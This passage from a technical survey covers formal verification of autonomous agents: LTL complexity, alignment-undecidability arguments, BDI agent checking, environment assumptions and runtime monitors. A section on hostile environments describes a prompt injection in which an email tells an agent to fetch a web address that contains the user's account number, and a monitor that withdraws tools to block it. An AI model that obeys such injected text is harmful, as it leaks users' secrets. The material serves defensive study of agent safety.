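A limit on retries makes the structure weak only if it applies to the robot's whole lifetime. If the robot gets three new attempts on every trip, then a trip with one attempt and a trip with two are different cycles through the dock. Under a lifetime limit, each retry reduces the number left, so the robot can never return to a joint state it was in before the retry.

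The earlier pallet robot is weak for a similar reason, since a blockage in (A, 1, back) strands it permanently. Both the pallet robot and the waiting robot have ten transitions, but only the waiting robot can carry on as before after a blockage.

The result for weak structures extends to some agents with unlimited memory. Demri and colleagues study programs with counters, where a transition may depend on a comparison such as "more parcels collected than delivered". LTL model checking is undecidable for such programs in general. But if no control state lies on more than one simple cycle, deciding whether some run satisfies a formula is NP-complete, so checking that all runs satisfy one is coNP-complete. Both results hold even if the formulas contain past operators and comparisons between counters.

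### Which formulas are easier

Restricting the formula can also reduce the complexity on arbitrary branching structures. Demri and Schnoebelen examined limits on the operators, the number of labels and the depth of nesting. Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, also restricted the Boolean connectives. Both papers' results are about whether some run satisfies a formula, so the table restates them for whether every run does.

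| Formulas allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|
| F, G and "and", with negation only on labels | NL-complete |
| F and G with all Boolean connectives | coNP-complete |
| All operators, but no nesting of temporal operators | coNP-complete |
| F, G and X, nested up to a fixed depth | coNP-complete |
| "Until", nested up to depth 2 | PSPACE-complete |
| "Until" with only two labels | PSPACE-complete |
| All operators, with fixed limits on both labels and nesting | NL-complete |

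The patterns "respond" and "reach repeatedly" use only F and G, so they belong to the coNP group. But formulas with two nested levels of "until" are already as hard to check as full LTL, so Demri and Schnoebelen concluded that low nesting alone does not explain why LTL model checkers work well in practice.

Lück and Meier (2015), in *LTL Fragments are Hard for Standard Parameterisations*, asked whether the exponential part of the running time can be made to depend on only one feature of the formula, such as its nesting depth or number of labels. They found the problem intractable in this sense for every set of temporal operators they considered. With the standard algorithm, the exponential part depends only on the formula's total length, so short formulas remain the safest case.

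The difficulty of checking also depends on how a formula combines its parts. Checking ten requirements of the form "whenever a happens, b follows eventually" together need not take much more work than checking them separately, because a run violates the list if it violates any one of them. Ten assumptions of the same form about the environment can add much more work, because a counterexample must satisfy all ten while violating the requirement. The automaton therefore has to track which responses are still due, and with ten independent pairs of events there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of due responses.

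## What if the agent and the environment are given as programs?

The running time of a path-checking algorithm depends on the length of the path. Path length is a fair measure of input size for a log, which lists every step. But agents and simulated environments are usually given as programs, and a short program can have a run far too long to write down.

A counter with n bits shows how large the difference can be. Let b₀ be the lowest bit and bₙ₋₁ the highest. A bit flips whenever all the bits below it are 1. With carry bits c₀, c₁, …, the whole counter takes about two short rules per bit, where bᵢ′ is the next value of bᵢ:

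c₀ = 1, cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ ∧ bᵢ, bᵢ′ = bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ.

With three bits, the counter goes through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111 and starts again, so its run is a loop of 8 states without a stem. Each further bit adds two rules and doubles the loop. At 64 bits, about 128 rules describe a loop of 2⁶⁴ states, and a computer that simulates a billion steps per second would need 585 years to go through it once. A description that is far smaller than the structure it defines, like this one, is called succinct.

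Anyone who knows what the rules do can see without simulating the counter that it will reach 111…1. A model checker would need shortcuts like this for every program.

### Reaching a bad state

Suppose the agent and environment are deterministic, their joint state consists of n bits, and a small circuit computes the next state from the current one. An algorithm can check whether they ever reach a bad state by simulating them, storing only the current state and a count of the steps. If it finds no bad state within 2ⁿ steps, the states have started to repeat and a bad one will never occur. The state and the count each take about n bits, so the problem is in PSPACE, although the simulation may take time exponential in n.

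The problem is also PSPACE-complete, and a different warehouse robot shows why it is so hard. This robot moves along a row of shelves, each with a tag in one of a few colours. At each step it reads the tag in front of it, may replace it, changes its mode and moves one shelf to the left or right, all according to a fixed table. The robot is a Turing machine, and the shelves are its tape. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a table that makes the robot enter the mode "alarm" exactly when the answer is yes, if the initial tags spell out the question. The number of shelves it needs is polynomial in the length of the question. A fast algorithm for deciding whether such a robot ever raises the alarm would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. This holds even though the requirement, G ¬alarm, is very short and both the robot and the warehouse are deterministic.

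Full LTL is no harder in this sense, because the memory-saving search through the product needs space polynomial in |φ| + log |K|, and log |K| is now proportional to n. *Complexity Issues in Finding Succinct Solutions of PSPACE-Complete Problems* instead turns the circuit into an LTL formula. For the counter, this formula fixes the initial bits and requires G (X bᵢ ↔ (bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ)) for every bit, along with the rules for the carries. The counter satisfies φ exactly when no trace satisfies both this formula and ¬φ, which a PSPACE algorithm can decide.

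So determinism no longer lowers the worst-case complexity. CTL also loses its advantage over LTL when the system is described by several programs running in parallel, a case that *The Complexity of Model Checking Concurrent Programs against CTLK Specifications* (Lomuscio and Raimondi) compares with explicit models.

| System and logic | Structure written out | Structure described by programs |
|---|---|---|
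| Deterministic, LTL | in AC¹(logDCFL) | PSPACE-complete |
| Branching, LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Branching, CTL | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Determinism still saves time if 2ⁿ is small enough to handle. The two-pass algorithm takes time proportional to |φ| × 2ⁿ, while the general method for branching systems also has a factor that is exponential in |φ|.

### Compressed logs

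Compressed logs raise a similar problem. A straight-line program is a list of rules in which each variable stands for a fixed string of symbols and earlier variables. Let T₀ be the labels of the original robot's five-step loop, T₁ = T₀T₀, T₂ = T₁T₁ and so on up to T₄₀. These 41 rules describe 2⁴⁰ round trips, or about 5.5 trillion steps.

Feng and colleagues credit Markey and Schnoebelen with the proof that checking an LTL formula on a compressed path is PSPACE-complete. The result for programs is the same, but the difficulty has a different source, because compressed paths are hard to check only when the formula is complicated. To find out whether "alarm" ever occurs on a compressed path, for example, an algorithm only has to look for it in the rules that the path uses.

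If the requirement is already a finite automaton, the check takes polynomial time. For each variable, the algorithm builds a table of which automaton states can lead to which others when the automaton reads that variable's string. It computes the table for T₁ from the table for T₀, then the table for T₂ from the table for T₁, and so on, so it needs 41 small tables instead of 5.5 trillion steps. *A PTIME-Complete Matching Problem for SLP-Compressed Words* (Markey and Schnoebelen, 2004) proved this problem P-complete. The algorithm doesn't make checking LTL formulas easy, because the automaton for a formula can be exponentially larger than the formula.

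Leaving out "until" does help. Zhang, Mathur and Viswanathan (2021), in *Checking LTL[F,G,X] on Compressed Traces in Polynomial Time*, read a finite trace from right to left. In that direction, F p can change only from false to true and G p only from true to false, so a formula's truth values change only a few times, however long the trace is. They tested the method by checking traces from open-source Java projects against ten rules for the correct use of iterators, files and similar objects. On average, compression shrank the traces more than 600-fold and made checking them 34 times faster. In one of their examples, a program passes its test, but the trace of 256 calls shows that it once fetched the next element of a set without first checking whether there was one.

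Some questions about compressed logs are hard even when they involve no temporal logic. One example is whether the events of a compressed plan occur in the same order in a compressed log, possibly with other events in between. *Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) proves that answering this is as hard as checking an LTL formula on a compressed path, even if there are only two kinds of event.

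### Checking an agent and finding one

Wooldridge and Dunne (2001), in *The Computational Complexity of Agent Verification*, studied the complexity of checking a given agent. Stewart reports that the basic version of this problem is PSPACE-complete, but the complexity depends on the task. Suppose the agent only has to reach a goal state within b actions, both programs run in polynomial time, and b itself (not just its number of digits) counts towards the size of the input. Then a single failed run is a short proof that the agent fails, so verification is in coNP. Verification becomes PSPACE-hard if judging a finished run is itself PSPACE-hard, or if runs can be exponentially long, as with the robot and its coloured tags.

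Agent design is the problem of deciding whether any agent can do the task in a given environment. Stewart classified its complexity in terms of the number of environment states and actions, for the history-dependent environments described earlier. The classes in the last column correspond to those in the third, but allow exponentially more time or memory.

| Environment states | Actions | Runs of up to b actions | Runs of up to 2ᵇ actions |
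|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | coNP-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |

The results are the same whether the agent has to reach a goal state or avoid a bad one. For the goal version with b actions, each row has a simple explanation:

- With two states, one of them the goal, an agent that hasn't succeeded yet has seen only the other state. It has nothing to react to, so a fixed list of b actions is a complete plan, and an algorithm can guess and check it.
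- With one action, there is only one possible agent. Design is then the same problem as verification, which confirms that verification can be coNP-complete.
- With two states and one action, there is a single run to follow until it reaches the goal or fails.
- With three states and two actions, the agent and the environment play a game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of two responses, and the agent needs a good reply to each.

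Three states are enough to make the problem PSPACE-hard because they are only the states that the agent sees. For a model checker, each history is a separate joint state.

Limiting the agent's memory makes design easier. Laurence and colleagues considered agents that react only to the current environment state, so a short look-up table describes the whole agent. Deciding whether some table works on every run is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an NP algorithm could solve if it got instant answers to coNP questions. In a deterministic environment, each table produces only one run, and the problem is NP-complete. If the environment depends only on its current state and the modeller lists its states explicitly, finding an agent with unrestricted memory takes polynomial time.

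### Where decidability ends

All these problems are decidable because either the joint system has finitely many states or its runs have a fixed maximum length. An algorithm can check a finite-state system even if its runs go on forever. If the runs have a maximum length, the algorithm can try every run, so the agent can have unlimited memory. Without either limit, the problems become undecidable, as in the earlier example of an environment that turns "bad" once some program halts. States made of real numbers can also make a problem undecidable. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues prove in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* that reachability is undecidable for certain neural-network agents.

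Several researchers have drawn conclusions about AI safety from this. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) models an agent as a program that computes its next action from the whole history of its actions and observations. Some histories are defined as good, and an agent is good if, after any good history, it picks an action that keeps the history good. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it is good. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what a program computes and some programs have it but others don't.

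The theorem needs a stronger assumption than the one Jilk makes. Jilk requires that after every good history and for every next observation, some good action exists. But the agent has to act before it makes that observation. Under the rule "drive if the aisle turns out to be clear, wait if blocked", for example, each outcome has a right action, but no agent can know in advance which outcome will occur. No agent satisfies this rule, so an algorithm that always answers "no" correctly decides whether a given agent does. The proof works if we assume instead that some program can always find an action that is good whatever follows. This assumption holds for most rules anyone would want to impose.

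Even after this repair, the theorem is about a procedure that must work for every program, so, as Jilk points out, it doesn't rule out a proof for one particular agent. It also doesn't rule out using a "governor", a separate program that passes on an action only if the rules allow it. Suppose a governor can see the original robot's exact battery charge. It lets the robot leave the dock only with a charge of at least 2, and drive on from the aisle to the shelf only with at least 3. It replaces any other action in the aisle or at the shelf with a drive inward. If nothing blocks the way and the robot starts with enough charge to get home, it always has at least 1 unit left in the aisle and 2 at the shelf. The battery requirement then holds for any controller behind the governor, including one with unlimited memory, and the proof requires checking 15 environment states.

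Jilk also objects that rules about actions don't guarantee good outcomes without a complete model of the world. This objection is unrelated to computability and applies to finite agents too.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also start from Rice's theorem and conclude that developers should build AI systems from components already proved to be aligned. They add that such a system should always halt. But a guarantee of halting is not enough to make harm decidable. For example, an agent could read a number n, simulate a fixed program for n steps, do harm if that program has halted by then, and stop. This agent always halts, so anyone can check it for a particular n by running it, but no algorithm can decide for every agent of this kind whether some n leads to harm. If n were limited to a finite range, running the agent on every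 n would settle the question.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims more broadly, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can certify a general AI's safety infallibly, completely and in reasonable time. For systems with unlimited inputs, the argument again uses Rice's theorem. For finite systems, it uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in all finite structures, whatever their size. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can check one fixed finite structure, but replies that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for whatever it turns into next.

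This reply doesn't work for an agent with a fixed amount of storage. If the agent can rewrite its own code, the code is part of its memory, so the joint states include every version of the agent that fits into the storage. A model checker treats a rewrite like any other transition. Trakhtenbrot's theorem becomes relevant only if the agent can add storage without limit.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The underlying theorem is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next modification preserves safety. But an algorithm can still certify some systems that keep changing. Suppose a robot switches every night between two controllers, and safety is a property of the controller in use, as in the paper. Checking both controllers is enough to certify lasting safety, even though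 the robot never stops changing.

For a fixed finite system, the paper's remaining argument is about how much computation verification takes. It uses a logic that can express every PSPACE property of ordered finite structures, and infers that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure unless P = PSPACE. But P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only polynomial-time procedures. The paper is still right that verification can be computationally hard, since even G ¬alarm is PSPACE-hard to check when the system is given as a program.

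### Too many states

The undecidability arguments therefore don't apply to a fixed agent with finite memory, but exhaustive search may still be infeasible. A language model that reads up to 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000^100,000, or 10^500,000, possible full contexts, compared with 10⁴⁷⁶ states in the train model mentioned earlier. A single context takes up only about 200 kilobytes, so, as with the counter, a small amount of memory produces a very large number of states.

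Engineers call this state explosion. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga point out in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that a model checker has to unfold a compact description at least partly to check it. The standard methods are designed to unfold as little as possible.

Symbolic model checking represents a set of states by a formula instead of a list. It often stores the formula as a binary decision diagram, a decision tree in which identical branches share one copy. Ten of the waiting robots in separate aisles have 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, joint states, but a formula can describe them all with ten short conditions, each requiring one robot to be in one of its seven states. The algorithm starts from the initial states, adds all their successors in a single operation, and repeats this until no new states appear. On the n-bit counter, each round adds only one state, so this takes about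 2ⁿ rounds. Repeatedly combining the transition relation with itself is much faster on the counter, because it gives all moves of up to two steps, then four, then eight, and so covers the whole loop in n rounds. For other systems, the formulas for these longer moves can become enormous.

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the modeller hopes are irrelevant. Every run of the real system is still possible in the smaller one, so if the smaller system satisfies an LTL formula, the real one does too. But a violation in the smaller system may be impossible in the real one. For example, in the graph that leaves out the original robot's mode, the robot can drive from the aisle with charge 2 to the shelf and end up back in the aisle with an empty battery. A tool can try to replay such a counterexample on the real system, find the step that fails, and restore the missing detail, in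 this case the mode.

Bounded model checking checks only runs up to some length k. It encodes "there is a run of at most k steps that violates the requirement" as a Boolean formula and passes it to a constraint solver. For the robot with the pallet, k = 2 is enough to find the run that strands it. But searching the first thousand steps of a 64-bit counter cannot show whether it ever reaches 111…1.

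To prove that a violation never happens, a solver can instead use an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the initial states, contains no bad state, and has no transition leading out of it. An example is the set of states in which the governed robot has enough charge to get home. Given such a set, the solver only has to check single steps, which is a coNP problem even if the system is given as a program. Finding the set is the hard part, and in the worst case its description is too large to write down.

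Spin generates states only as its search reaches them, which is called on-the-fly exploration. It can therefore find a violation near the initial state even when the system is extremely large. But to show that there is no violation, the search has to cover every reachable state, and if the agent is a language model, each new state may require a call to the model.

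## How can the environment be represented when it is not fully known?

A model checker explores only the transitions it is given. For the warehouse robot, τ listed every possible outcome of each action, but nobody can write such a list for a real building with other vehicles, loose pallets and ageing batteries. If the modeller leaves out a possible outcome, a positive result gives little assurance about the real robot. The original robot satisfies the battery requirement in the model, but a misplaced pallet could still strand it.

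### Letting the environment do anything

The cautious solution is to include too many transitions rather than too few, so that the model contains every run that can really occur. Because this over-approximates the environment, a property that holds in the model also holds in the real environment, but a counterexample may be a run that cannot occur there.

In the most extreme model, any of the 15 environment states can follow any action. All 30 joint states are reachable, and G (empty → dock) fails after one step, because the battery may drop from 2 to 0 while the robot is in the aisle, although no real drive uses that much charge. The only useful formulas that still hold describe the robot's own responses. For example, if we add a label for the mode "back", G (shelf → X back) holds because the robot changes its mode at the shelf whatever happens next.

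A better model includes what the modeller knows, such as how much charge a drive uses, and leaves only the rest open. The model of the waiting robot leaves only the traffic open. The robot meets the battery requirement under any traffic, but it fails G F shelf because it may have to wait forever. Whether this failure is a false alarm depends on whether traffic in the actual warehouse could make the robot wait forever.

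### Checking the agent's choices

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster leave the environment unrestricted and change the requirement. They prove that the agent never chooses an option that it believes will lead to something bad, rather than that nothing bad happens.

This requires an agent whose beliefs a model checker can read. The agents used are of the belief-desire-intention (BDI) type and are written in a language called Gwendolen. A Gwendolen program explicitly stores beliefs, goals and plans of the form "if this event occurs and I believe that, do the following". An intention is a goal for which the agent has selected a plan. The requirements are LTL formulas with extra operators, including B for "the agent believes", I for "the agent intends" and A for "the agent's last action was".

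The model checker Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the actual agent program on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to earlier points in the execution. Whenever the agent acts, a stand-in for the environment generates a random set of perceptions, and AJPF tries every possible set. With n yes-or-no perceptions, AJPF has up to 2ⁿ sets to try each time.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe three case studies. In the first, a robot searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person trapped by an earthquake. AJPF proved

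G (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)),

which means that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. AJPF also proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot really finds the person, they had to add that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person doesn't move. A theorem prover then derived the conclusion from these assumptions and the result from AJPF.

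The second case study used control software for satellites that fly in formation, which its developers had written and tested before anyone planned to verify it. These are some of the results, on a laptop:

| Agent and possible events | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite, no faults | It eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| One satellite, one thruster may fail | The same | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
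| One satellite, three thrusters may fail | It eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Leader of four satellites, one formation | It eventually believes they are in line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| Leader of four satellites, two formations | Whenever it believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

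All five results also depend on assumptions, for example that the satellite receives a flight plan when it asks for one. AJPF is slow because it executes real code to generate each state, and the check with three thrusters covered only about 3.5 states per second. The "unrestricted" environment therefore had limits in practice, and the second row allows only one particular thruster to fail. The checks still exposed cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre.

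The third case study was a cruise control, for which AJPF proved G (A accelerate → B safe). The cruise control's environment included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. Dennis and colleagues note that this may not be a false alarm, since a faulty sensor could send such reports.

Fisher and colleagues also describe an agent for an unmanned aircraft, checked against three of the British "Rules of the Air". One rule tells an aircraft to turn right if another approaches head-on. A second tells it to make its turns to the left near an aerodrome, unless it has been told otherwise. The formulas are

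G (B approaching → B direction_right),

G ((B change_heading ∧ B near_aerodrome ∧ ¬B told_otherwise) → ¬B direction_right).

If the agent held all four beliefs needed to trigger both rules, it would violate one of the rules. It can satisfy both formulas only if it never holds all four at once, for instance because it stops treating a turn as navigation once it has to avoid another aircraft.

These proofs cover the agent's decisions but not the accuracy of its beliefs. Suppose the warehouse robot's gauge is stuck at "full". The robot still obeys the rule "leave the dock only if the battery appears full", and a checker would confirm this in any environment. But from (A, 2, back) it reaches the dock with one unit left, reads "full", drives out again and runs out of power in the aisle. Fisher and colleagues accept this limit because they want to distinguish an agent that causes harm knowingly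 from one that was misinformed. They leave the reliability of beliefs to other methods.

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) reports that later researchers translated AJPF's models for the faster checkers Spin and PRISM. AJPF remains in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the code that will run in operation.

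### Adding assumptions

If the owner of the waiting robot knows that the aisle always clears eventually, the endless wait is a false alarm. A formula can exclude it. G F ¬aisle means that the robot is outside the aisle again and again, so the model checker should check

G F ¬aisle → G F shelf.

A counterexample would need a cycle that avoids the shelf but includes a state outside the aisle. The only cycles that avoid the shelf are the three waiting arrows, which all stay in the aisle, so the implication holds on every run.

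G F ¬aisle is a fairness assumption. Such assumptions exclude infinite runs in which something that stays possible never happens. *Verify LTL with Fairness Assumptions Efficiently* (2016) allows any LTL formula as an assumption, including more elaborate ones such as "a and X (b U c) holds infinitely often". *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) notes that a result verified under a fairness assumption guarantees nothing when the system does not behave fairly.

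A badly chosen assumption can hide a real fault. Suppose waiting does cost charge. As with the pallet, two blocked steps from (A, 2, back) then violate G (empty → dock). But the formula

G F ¬aisle → G (empty → dock)

is true on every run. A stranded robot never leaves the aisle again, so the assumption is false on exactly those runs where the requirement fails. The model checker would answer "yes" for a robot that strands itself.

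The assumption was a mistake because it was about the robot's position, which depends partly on the robot. An assumption about the environment should at least allow every finite run to continue in some way that satisfies it. We can instead add a label "blocked", true when something stands between the robot and the dock, and assume G F ¬blocked, "the way is clear infinitely often". Now the check fails, as it should, because the way can clear after the robot has run out of charge. No fairness assumption about the traffic can make the check pass, because fairness only restricts what happens in the long run and the failure occurs after two steps.

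The owner needs an assumption with a definite limit, such as G ¬(blocked ∧ X blocked), "the way is never blocked for two steps in a row". This assumption is still not enough with a 4-unit battery, because the robot returns from the shelf to the aisle with a charge of 1, and a single blocked step strands it. A 5-unit battery would make the assumption sufficient, because the robot would return with a charge of 2. The owner can use the counterexamples to find which combinations of assumption and design work.

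Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, use counterexamples in this way for a drone that inspects electricity pylons. They describe the environment entirely with LTL assumptions and use the model checker nuXmv to check whether these imply the property. Unlike Dennis and colleagues, they state the assumptions in terms of measurements such as altitude and distance, before the software converts measurements into symbols such as "battery low", so the check also covers the conversion code.

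One property was that the drone eventually visits all three inspection points, F (point_index = 3). Checking this required assuming that someone configures and starts the mission, that the operator never aborts it, and that from some time on nothing blocks the drone. Each check took a few seconds. One version of the model used real numbers for the measurements, and nuXmv checked it with bounded model checking. The other used bounded integers, which allowed a complete check but made the model less accurate.

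The last of these assumptions shows how easily an implication can become empty. The published formula is

F G (go_to_point ∧ point_index < 3 ∧ the distance to the next point shrinks).

As written, the assumption requires the index to stay below 3 forever, so the drone could never finish. If distances are integers, no run can satisfy the assumption, because a distance can't keep shrinking forever, and the implication would then be true for any drone. The intended formula was presumably "if the drone is heading for a point and has points left, the distance shrinks". A simple way to catch such errors is to check whether the model has any run that satisfies all the assumptions together.

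### Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Assumptions also save time, because the model checker can skip everything they exclude. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, measured this with AJPF and dealt with the risk that an assumption is wrong. They designed a small language for statements such as "when the car believes the driver is accelerating, it believes it is safe". A compiler turns each list of statements into two programs, an environment model for AJPF and a monitor that compares real events with the same list.

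AJPF took 12 minutes 7 seconds to check a cruise control in an unrestricted environment, generating 7,378 states. With two assumptions about the environment, it took 4 minutes 33 seconds and generated 2,947 states. For a simulated Mars rover with eight possible perceptions, AJPF ran out of memory in the unrestricted environment. With nine assumptions, it finished in 51 seconds and generated 10,438 states.

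One of the two cruise-control assumptions looks too strong. It excludes any run in which the car reaches the speed limit before the driver has accelerated, but the cruise control is supposed to bring the car up to that limit. So part of the saving may come from leaving out normal operation. The monitor would detect a violation of the assumption on the first ordinary drive.

In another experiment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control so that it never overrides the driver. Its safety property then held only under the assumption that the driver doesn't accelerate when it is unsafe. In the simulator, a driver who did so could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption when the driver accelerated. In the rover simulation, the team made the camera mast fail to open. The monitor would accept only the report "mast open" as the next event, so it raised an error when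 a wheel command came instead. The monitors took 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds per event on average, regardless of how long the system had been running.

An alarm of this kind means the proof no longer applies. It doesn't prevent the accident, so the system also needs a fallback, such as a safe stop or a human operator. A monitor can't detect a broken liveness assumption such as G F ¬aisle, because no finite log violates it. The owner can replace that assumption with a stronger one that a monitor can check, such as "the robot never spends more than ten steps in a row in the aisle".

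### Using probabilities

Probabilities can also exclude the endless wait. Suppose a vehicle blocks the waiting robot at each step with probability 0.9, independently of earlier steps. The probability that the robot is still blocked after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, and the probability that it waits forever is 0. An endless wait could begin at step 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the sum of these zero probabilities is still 0. G F shelf therefore holds with probability one, although it doesn't hold on every run, because the graph still contains the run in which the robot never leaves the aisle. *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (2022) says that a similar run is likely only if a "demonic entity" controls the system.

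The exact value of 0.9 doesn't matter. Kini and Viswanathan (2017), in *Complexity of Model Checking MDPs against LTL Specifications*, recall that a run of any finite Markov chain ends up, with probability one, in a strongly connected component that has no way out, and then visits every state in it infinitely often. For the waiting robot, this component is the round trip, which includes the shelf. For the robot with the pallet, it is the single state (A, 0, back).

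Varacca and Völzer, in *Temporal logics and model checking for fairly correct systems*, call a system fairly correct if it satisfies its specification under some fairness assumption. They show that for LTL and finite systems this is the same as satisfying the specification with probability one, and that checking it is as hard as ordinary model checking. For this to hold, the probabilities must not shrink towards zero. If the chance that the vehicle moves away is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the aisle could clear at any step, but the robot waits forever with probability one half.

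The actual probabilities become useful when a requirement fails in the long run. In the earlier example with a blocking probability of 0.1, the robot was more likely than not to be stranded by its seventh return from the shelf. With the 5-unit battery, this happens only at the 68th return. Both robots fail an LTL check, but logics such as PCTL, which Dantas and colleagues describe, can distinguish them because they can express "φ holds with probability at least p".

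Often the modeller knows some probabilities but not others. A Markov decision process represents this by having a scheduler, or adversary, choose an action at each step before chance picks the next state. If a requirement holds with probability one under every scheduler, it does so however the unknown choices are made. Checking this can take a lot of computation. Kini and Viswanathan report that the general problem for LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. For formulas whose only temporal operators are F and G, deciding whether some scheduler can violate the requirement with a probability above zero is NP-complete.

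### When the environment is hostile

Fairness and probability both rely on the environment not being adversarial. An attacker who wants to strand the warehouse robot will block it at exactly the two steps that matter, even if that would rarely happen by chance. The modeller then has to leave the attacker's choices unrestricted, and a single bad choice is enough for a counterexample.

Agents built on language models face this problem whenever they read a web page or an email. *RAISED* (2026) points out that observations are the only part of such an agent's context that comes from outside its trust boundary. The agent can't ignore all instructions in observations, because some are legitimate, such as "enter the code sent to your inbox". In the formal model, the text of the page is part of the environment's next state, and τ must allow every possible text.

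*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up Alice's account number and then summarises an email for her. The email tells the agent to fetch a web address that contains the account number. Some language models would obey and some wouldn't, so Dongol also lets the attacker choose whether the model obeys. A simple requirement for this agent is that it never fetches a page after reading untrusted text, written in LTL as G (untrusted → G ¬fetch). The requirement fails because the graph contains a run in which the agent reads the email and fetches the address.

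The requirement holds if a separate program, the monitor, withdraws the fetch tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. This result applies to every email anyone could write, without a list of known attacks. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its tool for sending messages, it can still send the secret before giving up the tool.

Unrestricted text also makes false alarms more common. Another of Dongol's agents sends Alice's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and the agent obeys, it breaks the rule against following instructions in emails, even though the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference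 agent also leaks. This definition compares pairs of runs that differ in the user's secrets, so it is not an LTL formula, which describes one run at a time.

Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that any such agent is secure in this sense if every tool an injected instruction could call is permanently withdrawn at the first untrusted read. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call and, for infinite runs, that a fairness condition holds on when the model follows such instructions. A monitor that blocks every call is also secure, so the owner has to check the task property separately. For example, an agent that has to answer an email after reading it can't do so without its sending tool.

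Dongol still limits what the attacker can do by excluding tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, who could read the query before choosing an answer. In an even narrower study of satellites, Dennis and colleagues took the list of possible messages from the code of the other satellites, so their proofs don't cover messages from an intruder.

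## How are neural-network agents checked against temporal formulas?

An algorithm can list the warehouse robot's joint states, or at least generate them one at a time. It can't do this if the agent's action function is a neural network and the environment's states are vectors of real numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. Even a narrow range of starting angles contains infinitely many initial states, each with its own run. Verification tools therefore rely mainly on bounded model checking, using constraints on real numbers instead of a Boolean formula.

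### One unit and one step as constraints

A neural network consists of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum x of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result. Most of the work described here uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), whose output is y = max(0, x). In their 2020 paper, Akintunde and colleagues encode such a unit with an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If x lies between l and u, the constraints are

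y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ x − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the constraints force y = x and x ≥ 0. If δ = 0, they force y = 0 and x ≤ 0. A problem with linear constraints on both whole-number and real variables is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which fast commercial solvers exist.

A step of the joint system also involves the environment, so τ must be piecewise linear, that is, made up of finitely many linear pieces. Tools approximate other functions, such as sine, with piecewise-linear ones. The constraints for one step then encode how the network computes an action from the current observation and how τ maps the state and action to the next state.

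Suppose a robot's network sets its speed to v = ReLU(c − 1), where c is the charge, a real number from 0 to 4. The robot slows down as the battery drains and stops at a charge of 1. A step at speed v uses v/2 units. Since c − 1 lies between −1 and 3, the constraints for one step are

v ≥ 0, v ≥ c − 1, v ≤ 3δ, v ≤ c − δ, c′ = c − v/2.

To check two steps, the tool writes these constraints twice with separate variables and uses c′ from the first copy as c in the second. Suppose the robot starts with a charge between 2 and 3, and the owner wants the charge after two steps, c₂, to be above 1.2. The tool adds the starting range and the negated requirement, c₂ ≤ 1.2. The constraints have no solution, so all the infinitely many runs meet the requirement. If the owner wanted a charge above 1.3 instead, the solver could return the charges 2, 1.5 and 1.25 as a counterexample.

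Every ReLU needs its own δ at every step, so 100 units over 10 steps give 1,000 variables and up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the computation needed still quickly becomes too much as runs get longer.

### Unrolling an agent with memory

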